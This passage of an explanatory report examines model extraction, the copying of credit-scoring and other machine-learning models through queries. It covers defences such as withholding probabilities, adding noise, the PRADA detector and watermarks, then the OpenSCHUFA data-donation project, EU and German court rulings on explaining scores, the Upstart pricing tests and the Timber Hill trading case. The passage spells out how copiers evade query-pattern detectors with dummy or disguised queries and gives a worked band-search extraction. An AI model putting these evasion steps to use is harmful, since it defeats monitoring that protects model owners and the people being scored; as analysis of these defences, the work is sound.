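The 2016 experiments showed that hiding probabilities slows copying but doesn't prevent it. The protection seems to depend partly on how many different answers a model can give. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, copies of a classifier with 200 classes reached 54.8% accuracy when trained on full probabilities and only 18.0% when trained on the chosen class alone. The same change lowered the accuracy of copies from 92.4% to 91.6% for a traffic-sign model with 43 classes, and from 59.3% to 54.7% for an eye-disease model with five. The number of classes doesn't fully explain the differences, since copies of a ten-class model lost more than 17 points. But a decision to approve or refuse has only two possible values, and these results give a lender little reason to expect much protection from hiding the probability behind it.

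Many lenders would prefer to publish bands instead of exact probabilities. The example lender in the previous section has hidden weights of 0.04 on income (in thousands of dollars) and −3 on credit utilisation, and a constant of −1. Suppose it reports only whether the probability of repayment is below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.5, between 0.5 and 0.8, or higher. A copier sets utilisation to zero, varies the income and finds that the band changes at $25,000 and again at about $59,700. The probabilities at those edges are 0.5 and 0.8, so the log-odds are 0 and 1.386. The weight on income is therefore 1.386/34.7, or 0.04, and the constant is −1. Fixing income at $50,000 and varying utilisation gives an edge at 0.33 and a weight of about −3. Finding each edge by repeated halving takes seven to ten queries, so the copier needs about thirty queries instead of three.

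Withholding details of explanations has a similarly modest effect. Magara and colleagues tested a service that hid the edges of LIME's feature bands. Their copier calculated the edges itself, chose its queries better than an earlier attack had, and requested no explanations. On data with continuous features, its copies were 16.3 percentage points more faithful than those from the earlier attack without the edges, and 7.0 points more faithful than those from the same attack with them. The copier received probabilities and knew which type of model it was copying, so the result doesn't extend to a lender that returns only decisions.

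### Adding noise to the answers

An owner can also make the answers slightly wrong. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for accounts that a detector has already flagged, while other customers still receive the true scores. The method adds random noise to the model's logits, the raw totals that the model converts into probabilities. The owner chooses how much accuracy the flagged account should lose, and a formula fitted to the model gives the amount of noise required. Across more than thirty combinations of model and data set, the accuracy of the answers came within about 1% of the target on average, and copies trained on the noisy answers generally lost accuracy to match.

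If the owner adds random noise to the scores, the copier can send the same query repeatedly and average the replies. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 100 replies has a standard deviation of only 0.05. The owner can prevent this by generating the noise from the input, so that identical queries return identical answers. The copier must then use near-duplicate queries, which are easy to make with financial data because an income of $50,001 will do nearly as well as $50,000.

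*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that randomly falsifying a service's yes-or-no answers increases the number of queries a copier needs by only a logarithmic factor. The increase is small because the copier can repeat a query and take the majority answer. If one answer in ten is false and the copier sends the same query five times, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time.

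A copier can also average out the errors by fitting one model to many noisy answers, without cleaning up each answer separately. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical guarantee covers only the recovery of a single input's true scores. For the three-number lender above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would leave a typical error of only about 0.03 in the copy's totals after 1,000 queries, each about a different applicant. More complicated models would need more queries, but the error would shrink in the same way.

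Noise does much more harm in lending than in image recognition. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and no utilisation has a total of 0.2 and a 55% estimated chance of repaying, so the example lender approves her. With the same noise, the lender would refuse her about 34% of the time, because her total would fall below zero. The lender must give her reasons for a refusal, but none of the factors it scored could truthfully explain one caused by random noise.

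Wang and colleagues regard the milder penalty as an advantage because an owner that doesn't have to ban suspicious accounts can flag more of them. In credit scoring it is a disadvantage. A lender whose account is blocked knows at once and can complain, but a wrongly flagged lender might misjudge borrowers for months without knowing that its supplier had altered the scores. Rounding the scores is safer because it applies the same rule to every applicant and the customer can see it.

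### How PRADA detects a copier

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) presents one of the first general detectors of model extraction. The detector measures the distances between a customer's queries and ignores the content of individual ones. Distances between randomly chosen points roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected distances between ordinary queries to follow a similar pattern. Copiers often create new queries by shifting old ones by a fixed step, which produces a spike in the distances at that length.

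The detector processes each customer's queries in order:

1. Note which class the model assigns to the new query, such as "approve".
2. Measure the distance from the new query to each stored query of the same class, and record the smallest.
3. Store the new query too, unless it is unusually close to one already stored. This saves memory.
4. Once there are more than 100 recorded distances, discard any more than three standard deviations from the average.
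5. Calculate how closely the remaining distances fit a bell curve, and raise an alarm if the fit falls below a threshold.

The measure of fit is the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

*W* = (Σ *a*ᵢ*x*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²,

where *x*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest distance, *x̄* is the average and the constants *a*ᵢ reflect the spacing expected in a normal sample. *W* lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a poor fit.

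Juuti and colleagues tried the detector on two image models. On the model that read handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 produced no false alarms. The detector caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, shortly after they switched from real images to synthetic ones. It caught a third, adapted from the 2016 work on neural networks, only after 5,560 queries.

The traffic-sign model was harder to protect. A threshold of 0.87 caused no false alarms but missed one of the four attacks. Raising it to 0.94 caught all four but caused many false alarms when a simulated car sent successive photographs of the same sign as it approached. Lenders also send clusters of similar queries, such as when a loan officer tries several loan amounts for one applicant or a bank rescores the same customers every month.

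PRADA also starts too late to protect the simplest credit models. It cannot detect an attack until it has 100 distances, and by then a copier who can see precise probabilities could usually have finished copying a logistic regression.

A copier who knows how the detector works can add dummy queries to restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would add three to ten times the original number of queries. For example, one attack on the digit model would need 14,274 dummies to hide 1,600 useful queries. They calculated these figures from the distances without generating the dummy queries, and several simple ways of making them failed to fool the detector, so the real number could be higher. A copier can also send ordinary images instead of synthetic queries. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* notes that PRADA was not built to catch this attack.

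In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) retested PRADA on queries to language models. The original version flagged 51.6% of innocent users and 49.0% of copiers, slightly worse than chance. They also adapted PRADA to text and tested it alongside their own detector, which compares a batch of 1,500 queries with past traffic from innocent customers. A separate model turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector then checks whether queries in each of these two groups resemble each other more than they resemble queries in the other group.

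| Share of the batch sent by a copier | Batches flagged by the new detector | Batches flagged by adapted PRADA |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

False alarms matter because copiers are rare. If one of a score seller's 1,000 customers is copying the model, the seller would have to investigate about 73 innocent customers in each round of checks at a false-alarm rate of 7.3%, compared with about three at 0.3%.

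The new detector also has weaknesses. It flagged only 1.2% of 100-query batches in which a copier had sent 5% of the queries. In another test with copiers sending 5% of queries, choosing queries closer to normal traffic lowered the detection rate from 84% to 70%, but also lowered the copies' fidelity from 78% to 70%. The most serious problem arose when the traffic that the detector treated as normal already included copiers' queries. When these made up 5% of that traffic, the detector flagged 62.7% of innocent batches. A score seller that installs such a detector after years of trading would have to be confident that none of its existing customers had been copying.

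### The limits of watching queries

Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) observe in *MISLEADER* that most defences assume a copier's queries look unusual. The detector in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* was much less accurate when they did not. It distinguished a copier's general photographs from genuine queries to a traffic-sign model 99% of the time. When the protected model recognised everyday objects, which also appeared in the copier's photographs, the detector caught 63% of the copier's queries and correctly passed only 56% of the genuine ones. The paper concludes that a copier with plenty of data from the same population as the model's real users would be "virtually undetectable", and a bank already has such data in its own applicants' files.

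A 2023 theorem formalises the limit of defences that judge customers only by the pattern of their queries. It shows that no computationally efficient defence of this kind can protect all models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent from being copied, while still letting honest customers use them freely. The theorem assumes that a well-known problem in cryptography is as hard as cryptographers believe.

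That problem is called learning parity with noise. It involves a secret string of zeros and ones. Each clue lists some positions in the string and gives their parity, which is whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. A computer can quickly work out the string from enough correct clues. If a fraction of the clues are false, nobody knows an efficient way to find the string, or even to distinguish the clues from random bits.

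A copier can exploit this difficulty to disguise its queries. It gives them a hidden structure based on a secret, then uses the secret to interpret the answers. To everyone else, the queries look like a random sample of ordinary ones, and a detector that could reliably pick them out could also solve the parity problem. The copier can choose all its queries in advance, without knowing how the detector works.

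Nobody has turned the proof into a practical attack on a credit model. An extension to a wider range of populations covers only models that depend on a few features, and it requires the features to vary independently. In real credit files, income, debts and the age of accounts tend to be correlated. The theorem also doesn't rule out checks that use information other than the queries. For example, a score seller can ask a bank why its query volume has doubled, or include a right to audit the bank's systems in the contract.

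### Recognising a copy afterwards

A watermark is a peculiarity that an owner plants in a model's answers so that a copy will reproduce it. *DAWN* (2019) describes a service that returns false answers to a small number of a customer's queries and records them. A model trained on the service's answers may learn the false ones too. The owner can later submit the same queries to a suspect model and count how many of the false answers it returns.

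Suppose an owner has falsified 50 decisions, and an independently built model would match 20% of them, or about 10, by chance. If the suspect model matches 40, the probability that an independently built model would match at least that many is less than one in a billion billion, assuming that the matches are independent. The evidence would therefore be strong even if the suspect model had failed to learn some of the falsified decisions.

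Such marks are hard to use in credit models. *DAWN* was tested on image-recognition networks, which can memorise isolated exceptions. A scorecard with a few dozen weights is too simple to do that, so a copy in that form would probably not reproduce the false answers. The owner also has to query the copy to check for the marks, and a lender that uses the copy internally has no reason to allow that unless a court orders it. Each mark is also a wrong answer about somebody. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* warns that false answers may be unacceptable in uses such as detecting malicious software, and a wrongly refused loan is at least as hard to defend. An owner could restrict the marks to invented applicants, but only if it could identify them.

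Companies that sell data can use a simpler method, adding a few invented entries to their records. If a non-existent house turns up in a rival's property database, the rival will struggle to explain it as independent research. An invented entry harms nobody as long as it doesn't concern a real person or property. However, it proves only that data was copied, and a scraper that looks up known addresses will never retrieve it.

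An owner that planted nothing can still check whether a rival's model makes the same errors as its own. Suppose each model misjudges 20 borrowers out of the same 100. If the errors were unrelated, the models would share about four. Independently built models can share more than that, because some borrowers surprise every lender, such as those with spotless files who default after losing a job. The owner should therefore also count the errors its model shares with models that other firms are known to have built independently. If those share 14 errors with the original on average, an overlap of 16 with the rival's model is weak evidence of copying.

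Arbitrary errors are better evidence of copying. If a programming mistake makes the original score 61-month loans as though they ran for 16 months, a rival whose model does the same would struggle to explain the match as coincidence. Such errors are most likely to survive in a copy built to match the original's outputs. A rival that retrains its copy on later repayment records may remove them, and much of the evidence with them.

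### What official guidance asks of firms

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers attacks against machine learning and ways to mitigate them. NIST warned of significant challenges in mitigating such attacks and urged researchers to develop better methods, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*.

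Financial supervisors mostly address model extraction through general duties to keep AI systems secure. In December 2025, Germany's regulator, BaFin, issued guidance on applying the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act to AI. The guidance is aimed particularly at banks and insurers and covers security at every stage of an AI system's life, including risks from outside suppliers (Regulation Tomorrow, *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI*, 2025). BABL AI's *BaFin Issues AI ICT Risk Guidance* lists adversarial attacks and model manipulation among the regulator's concerns. Firms must fit their AI systems into existing arrangements for protection, detection, response and recovery.

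Singapore's central bank issued guidelines in October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The requirements on oversight and risk management start in October 2027, and the controls over each system's life cycle start in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) reports that the life-cycle controls in the draft version included cybersecurity and arrangements with outside AI suppliers.

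In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced rules from 2011 and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional AI models such as credit scores but excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. Model risk management mainly addresses the harm to a bank from relying on a faulty model, so it applies more directly to a bank that receives deliberately altered scores than to the company protecting the scoring model.

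The US Treasury's February 2026 framework for AI in financial services contains 230 control objectives, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. It isn't binding, but ZwillGen expects it to become a reference point in examinations, supplier oversight and contract negotiations (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026). A bank and its score supplier may therefore set query limits, logging and audit rights in the same contract that forbids the bank to copy the model.

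## SCHUFA and Dun and Bradstreet: rebuilding a credit score from what people are told

Germany's main credit bureau, SCHUFA, holds data on about 68 million people, nearly all the country's adults. Around 11,000 companies can use these data to judge whether a customer will pay (Jäger, 2026, *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*). Outsiders can't get SCHUFA scores for invented people, but anyone can request their own file, and in 2018 two non-profit groups asked the public to do so and share the results. Each donated report paired a person's data with the scores SCHUFA had calculated from them, so it worked like a query, except that nobody had chosen the input.

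### The OpenSCHUFA project

The German branch of the Open Knowledge Foundation ran OpenSCHUFA with AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. The project launched in February 2018, and people made more than 8,000 requests to SCHUFA in the first week, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation's *We crack the Schufa, the German credit scoring* (2018).

Each volunteer requested a free report, waited several weeks for SCHUFA to post it on paper, photographed the main table and uploaded the picture without any name. AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA* (2018) lists the optional questions that came with the upload, on age, gender, country of birth, income, postcode, number of children, recent moves and missed payments. The answers were meant to help analysts look for discrimination. Software turned the photographs into text, which data journalists from Spiegel Online and the Bavarian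 public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed.

The campaign generated about 100,000 requests to companies in ten months, more than 30,000 of them to SCHUFA, but only a little over 3,000 people donated their reports (Open Knowledge Foundation, 2018). CJR's *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019) gives one reason for the low number. To protect donors' anonymity, the organisers had not collected email addresses, so they couldn't remind anyone to upload a report that arrived weeks later.

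When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, SCHUFA began sending people reports with less information. The new reports left out, for example, the scores from different versions of its formula. The foundation could not use reports issued after that date, and it also had to drop a plan to recruit donors from groups missing from the sample.

The journalists analysed about 2,000 reports, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*. They found that some people had poor scores even though SCHUFA held nothing negative about them. Younger men scored worse than older men, and people who had moved often also tended to score worse. Köppen's *Why Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Is So Important* recounts that SCHUFA had stored at most three pieces of business information for almost a quarter of the people in the data. It nevertheless gave scores as precise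 as 97.41%.

The Open Knowledge Foundation concluded that a procedure that gives bad scores to people without debts or defaults is "broken". That doesn't follow, because a score is a forecast and some people with clean files will later fail to pay. To show that the forecasts were poor, the journalists would have needed to know who defaulted afterwards.

Their comparison of score versions is better evidence, because an unrepresentative sample can't explain a gap between two scores for the same person. SCHUFA sold scores tailored to each industry and kept older versions in use alongside newer ones, so some reports showed several scores for one person. In one case, versions 2 and 3 differed by up to 10%. The sample is unrepresentative, so it can't show how common such gaps are. SCHUFA retired version 1 in June 2018 and scheduled version 2 for retirement a year later.

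SCHUFA answered the editors' questions at length, but AlgorithmWatch reports that it forbade them to quote or summarise the answers. In public, it objected that the sample amounted to 0.0042% of the 67.5 million people on file, according to bank und markt's *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018). That percentage is a poor measure of the quality of the evidence. It amounts to about 2,800 people, and a random sample of that size would estimate any share of the population to within about two percentage points.

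But the donors were not a random sample. The foundation acknowledged that they came mainly from certain social groups, and bank und markt, a trade magazine for bankers, suspected that people with disappointing scores were more likely to take part. If so, the data contained too many clean files with poor scores.

Nobody worked out the formula. The main obstacle was probably not a lack of reports or the rounding of the scores. Tramèr and colleagues had copied simple models with fewer queries, and rounding probabilities to four decimals, the same precision as SCHUFA's percentages, had not hindered their equation solving.

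The inputs were a bigger problem, because SCHUFA's formula drew on about 250 data attributes, and the reports listed facts such as accounts and loans without showing how SCHUFA combined them. Short files also added little, since hundreds of people with one bank account and no loans all supply much the same equation.

A leak at another German bureau, Infoscore, revealed far more than OpenSCHUFA, which had only been able to suggest that age and sex played some part in SCHUFA's scores. The activist Lilith Wittmann found that a 50-year-old received 15 points more than a 25-year-old, and women 11 more than men, according to heise's *Major data leak*. Infoscore attributed the incident to two partner companies and said its own systems were unaffected.

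German law at the time let SCHUFA keep its scoring formula secret. In January 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled that such a formula can be a trade secret, because competitors could adopt it if they learned its details. The court also saw a public interest in secrecy, since disclosure would make the scores less predictive.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The next challenge to that position began in Austria, when a phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness too low. The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that a trade secret excused it from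 saying more.

An Austrian court held in 2019 that this was not enough. The decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, considered that the company had already met its obligation. CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to determine what Dun & Bradstreet still owed her. According to Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the expert listed four items:

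- the personal data used to form each factor, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation. Disclosing all of this would have come close to handing over the model, because CK would have received the formula, a year of test cases and the edges of the bands, which copiers of Amazon's income model had to search for.

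The Court of Justice ruled in CK's case on 27 February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Giving her only an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

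The company can therefore keep the formula private even if it is not a trade secret, because the Court's objection is that the formula would explain too little to an ordinary person. A model's complexity does not excuse the company from giving an explanation. Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"* describes a lower and an upper limit on that explanation, which must let people check whether the processing was lawful and exercise their other rights, but may not overwhelm them with formulas and technical documents.

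The Court's suggestion could be more useful to a copier than a general description, because an answer like "You would have passed with one fewer loan" is a counterfactual, and counterfactuals can greatly speed up extraction. But each person may ask only about her own file, and a company can phrase the answer too coarsely to be of much use in an equation.

A company can still argue that the required explanation would expose a trade secret, but it must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the person's right of access against the company's interest in secrecy and decides how much the person receives. For example, an authority might let a bureau withhold the points it gives for each length of residence but require it to disclose that a recent move lowered the score. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a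 trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

This procedure has practical problems. Stibbe notes that most data protection authorities have no power to decide whether something is a trade secret, so disputes may have to go to another court. It is also unclear how much a company must hand over, and thieves may target the authorities' computer systems. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) suggests that the uncertainty may deter companies from claiming trade secret protection. A bureau might rather give the customer a fuller explanation than send its formula to a regulator.

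The Court of Justice only interprets EU law in such cases, so it left CK's own dispute to the court in Vienna.

### How SCHUFA came to publish its points

The right to an explanation applies to automated decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it decisively. This largely prevents a bureau from arguing that the bank or phone company makes the decision.

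German courts then disagreed about what SCHUFA and its competitors had to tell people about their scores. In April 2025 a court in Bayreuth held that a bureau must explain which data affect a score, how they affect it and with what weight, and that it can't withhold this information as a trade secret (LG Bayreuth, *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025*). Another court dismissed a similar claim because it regarded the weights as trade secrets. In November 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled on the case of a woman whose loan application failed after SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%. The court found SCHUFA's explanation inadequate, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. It ordered the data protection authority to act but let the authority decide how, according to IHK Saarland.

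The Federal Court of Justice took up the question on 21 October 2026, set aside the judgments in four SCHUFA cases and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing (n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026)). According to Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026), the right to details of the calculation depends on whether a company based its decision mainly on the score. SCHUFA does not have to disclose anything further for now, but Hesse's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) reports that the court made it easier for consumers to prove their case. This matters because refused customers rarely know how the bank used their score.

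By then SCHUFA had already changed its approach. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a new score that replaces the 250 or so attributes with twelve criteria. SCHUFA presents its openness as voluntary, while Huertas (2026), in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, notes that commentators thought the EU rulings had made it effectively unavoidable. Each criterion earns a published number of points, and the total lies between 100 and 999. Jäger gives the ranges:

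| Criterion | Points | What earns the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | No default on record |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past year | 0–117 | None |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | 0–99 | None or one |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 15 years or more |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | A long-standing contract |
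| Instalment loans taken out, past year | 0–66 | None |
| Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | 0–61 | Up to three years, or no loan |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | A current mortgage or a guarantee |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Identity verified |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | Over two years, or no credit line |
| Instalment loan record | 0–19 | A loan repaid as agreed |

SCHUFA also publishes the steps within each range. For current accounts and credit cards, it gives 117 points for no inquiries or new contracts in the past year, 82 for one, 44 for two and none for three or more. Ten years at the same address earn 63 points, and the first seven months at a new one earn none (SCHUFA). Someone who moves after ten years and opens their first new bank account in a year therefore loses 63 + 35 = 98 points, if nothing else changes. If a person has an unpaid default on record, SCHUFA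 calculates no score and tells the company that the default exists.

The Court of Justice had suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, and with this table they can work out any such change themselves. The table also gives a copier everything that model extraction is meant to recover, since anyone who has a person's SCHUFA file can use it to calculate the same score.

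Even if SCHUFA had kept the points secret, volunteers could probably have worked them out. Four of the twelve criteria (defaults, account inquiries, address and oldest credit card) have about 32 steps in total, so the whole table may have around a hundred. If each report showed the total score and the facts behind all twelve criteria, a few hundred reports would probably be enough to work out every point value, provided they were varied enough. OpenSCHUFA collected more than 3,000 reports, but for a much more complicated formula.

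The new table is consistent with some of what the journalists inferred about the old formulas, but it can't confirm it. Moving house, for example, does lower the score. SCHUFA says that it uses neither age nor sex, but scoring people on how long they have held a credit card favours older people, since a 22-year-old can't have held one for 15 years. Someone with no credit card gets 24 points, more than someone who got their first card less than a year ago.

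Publishing the table has not satisfied everyone. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a review by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) of complaints made between March and May 2026, describes people who asked why their score had fallen and received only general explanations. One man with more than €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts objected to his score of 695. None of the twelve criteria counts savings or income, so the table does explain why his money didn't help him. The federation selected striking cases, so they don't show how common such complaints are.

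A refused customer may also be looking at the wrong formula, because the bank may have used an older score. When SCHUFA published *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, only about a quarter of the companies that used its industry scores had switched to the new one, and the changeover runs until the end of 2028. For the older scores, SCHUFA describes the types of data it uses, such as past defaults and credit use, which reveals much less than a table of points would.

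A rival bureau with comparable records could adopt the points in SCHUFA's table, as the Federal Court of Justice had feared in 2014, but a newcomer without such records could do little with them. SCHUFA's willingness to publish the table suggests that its market position depends more on its files on 68 million people than on the formula, at least now that the formula is so simple.

### What US lenders must disclose

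A US lender that refuses credit must give its reasons, but it need not disclose the weight of each factor or how close the applicant came to approval. If the lender relied on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires that the applicant receive the score, its date and source, the range of possible scores, and the key factors that lowered it. The law limits these factors to four, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries. The applicant can also get a free copy of her credit report from the bureau that supplied it.

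A group modelled on OpenSCHUFA could therefore collect the score, its main negative factors and most of the underlying data from each American who was refused credit, which is more than most German donors received in 2018. But the report may have changed since the lender obtained the score, and people whose applications succeeded would be harder to recruit on the same terms. The lender's model would also remain mostly hidden, because applicants see the bureau's score, not the lender's internal one.

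Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, gives consumers a right to data that a financial company holds about the products they use, including transactions, charges and account usage. It exempts confidential commercial information, including algorithms that produce credit scores or other risk scores. Congress protected these algorithms as a category, while EU law requires an authority or court to weigh each disputed claim.

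The exemption limits only what a company must hand over under section 1033. It doesn't remove the duty to give reasons for a refusal or forbid anyone to infer the algorithm from its answers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in its 2024 rule on the section that information is not exempt merely because an algorithm used or produced it, so a company would still have to disclose an interest rate, for example. In October 2025 a federal court stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsidered it.

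### Testing Upstart's loan offers

None of these disclosures directly measures the effect of a single factor. An outsider can measure it by changing one answer between quotes, as Rondina and colleagues did with Italian car insurance. The Student Borrower Protection Center, an American advocacy group, tried this on Upstart, an online lending platform that considers applicants' education. It published the results as *Educational Redlining* in February 2020.

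The Center described a 24-year-old New Yorker with a bachelor's degree who earned $50,000 a year as an analyst, had $5,000 in savings and wanted to borrow $30,000. It changed only the college. Over a five-year loan, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,499 more than a graduate of New York University, or roughly $58 a month. A graduate of New Mexico State University, where many students are Hispanic, would have paid about $1,724 more than the New York University graduate.

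For this one applicant, only the college could account for a stable difference between the quotes. The comparison does not show how much the college mattered to other applicants, or whether Upstart's model treated Black and white borrowers differently overall. Three colleges are also too few to reveal how the model used colleges to set prices. It later emerged that Upstart had grouped colleges partly by their students' average entrance-test scores, a practice it then dropped. Quotes for dozens of colleges might have revealed that pattern.

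Upstart disputed the report and pointed to the fair-lending tests it carried out under an agreement with the CFPB. In results the bureau published in 2019, Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. These figures are consistent with the Center's, because a lender can offer most people better terms than its competitors and still charge a Howard graduate more than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University.

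The dispute led Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to agree in December 2020 that the law firm Relman Colfax would review the model from inside. The firm reported in 2021 that the model approved Black applicants substantially less often than white ones, but it did not find a comparable gap in interest rates. A test based on the prices offered to one invented graduate could not have detected the gap in approvals.

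### Who can use these disclosures to copy a model

Anyone who can combine thousands of credit files is a greater threat to a model's owner than any one refused applicant. OpenSCHUFA lost about 90% of its potential data because it relied on volunteers with paper reports. An app whose users let it read their credit files and scores electronically could collect far more data for this purpose, unless its contract with the bureau forbade that use.

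Banks that buy scores in bulk have little need for disclosure laws, because an explanation written for a refused customer would add little to what the banks can already infer.

Courts and regulators may see much more than any of these, including the formula, but only under a duty of secrecy. The GDPR imposes this duty on the staff of data protection authorities, and the EU's trade secrets directive forbids the parties, lawyers and experts in a trade secrets case from using or disclosing what the court has identified as confidential. CK's expert would have given the formula to CK herself, and being turned down by a phone company did not put her under such a duty.

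## Timber Hill: two traders who worked out a market maker's algorithm

On a stock exchange, a trader can buy a few shares from a market maker's algorithm and see its new price at once, whereas OpenSCHUFA's volunteers waited weeks for each answer. In late 2007 and early 2008, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, two Norwegian day traders who did not know each other, used such trades to work out how one algorithm moved its prices, and made money from it. Prosecutors charged both with market manipulation, but Norway's Supreme Court (Høyesterett) acquitted them by three votes to two in *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012).

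The algorithm belonged to Timber Hill, a subsidiary of the American broker Interactive Brokers. The algorithm usually quoted prices all day to earn the spread between its buying and selling prices. It raised both prices after somebody bought from it and lowered both after somebody sold to it. Market makers have good reason to do this after a large purchase, because the buyer may know something they don't. But Timber Hill's algorithm moved its prices no matter how few shares were traded, even when most of the shares it was offering remained unsold.

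Larsen and Veiby noticed this by watching orders and trades, and guessed that they were dealing with a computer. Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper that the system was "fairly obvious", according to Information Age: "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves." A few trades were enough because the men only had to know how a small trade would change the next price, not how Timber Hill chose its opening prices. They could learn most of that by seeing similar price rises after two purchases of different sizes.

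### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the algorithm starts by offering to buy at 100 kroner and sell at 101, for up to 2,000 shares at each price. It moves both prices by 0.50 kroner after every trade, whatever the trade's size.

| Trade | Price | Algorithm's new buying and selling prices |
|---|---|---|
| Trader buys 2,000 shares | 101.00 | 100.50 and 101.50 |
| Buys 10 | 101.50 | 101.00 and 102.00 |
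| Buys 10 | 102.00 | 101.50 and 102.50 |
| Buys 10 | 102.50 | 102.00 and 103.00 |
| Buys 10 | 103.00 | 102.50 and 103.50 |
| Buys 10 | 103.50 | 103.00 and 104.00 |
| Sells 2,000 | 103.00 | 102.50 and 103.50 |
| Sells 50 | 102.50 | 102.00 and 103.00 |

The trader pays 207,125 kroner and receives 211,125, a profit of 4,000 before commission. The fifty extra shares break even, so the whole profit comes from the block of 2,000. If *s* is the spread, *k* the step and *n* the number of small purchases, the profit on each share in the block is

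(*n* + 1)*k* − *s*.

Here that is 6 × 0.50 − 1, or 2 kroner. One small purchase would only have recovered the spread, and each one after that added 1,000 kroner to the profit on the block.

The trick depends on the algorithm moving its prices by the same amount whatever the size of the trade. If it instead moved them by 0.50 kroner for 2,000 shares and by proportionately less for smaller trades, the five small purchases together would raise the price by little more than 0.01 kroner. The trader would then lose about 1,050 kroner on the same sequence.

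In practice, Timber Hill's algorithm often bid for fewer shares than the men had to sell, so they sold in several steps, and each sale lowered the price they got for the next. They also ran the sequence in reverse, selling a block, pushing the price down with small sales and buying the block back. Either way, they had to finish within a few minutes, before another trader disrupted the sequence, and they sometimes lost money. They chose shares that few other people were trading: Hafslund's B shares, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell's B shares.

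Each of Larsen's and Veiby's purchases moved the price, so an order that tested the algorithm could also push the price in a profitable direction. Tramèr and colleagues' queries, by contrast, did not change the models on BigML and Amazon.

### Convictions in 2010, acquittals in 2011 and 2012

The Oslo exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms several times from December 2007. On 14 March 2008 the price of Odfjell's B shares swung so sharply that the exchange halted trading in them. *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, a Financial Times report reprinted by AmCham Norway, says Larsen later blamed some larger trades he had placed while "bored in Florida", waiting for his family to wake up. Kjøde (2010), in *Robotsaken*, told a seminar for securities firms that the exchange had examined well over 100 episodes, and that three of its member firms accounted for 80% to 90%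 of the volume in most of them.

The two men had placed thousands of trades, according to the Financial Times. The indictment covered 72 episodes, each a chain of trades like the one above.

| | Veiby | Larsen |
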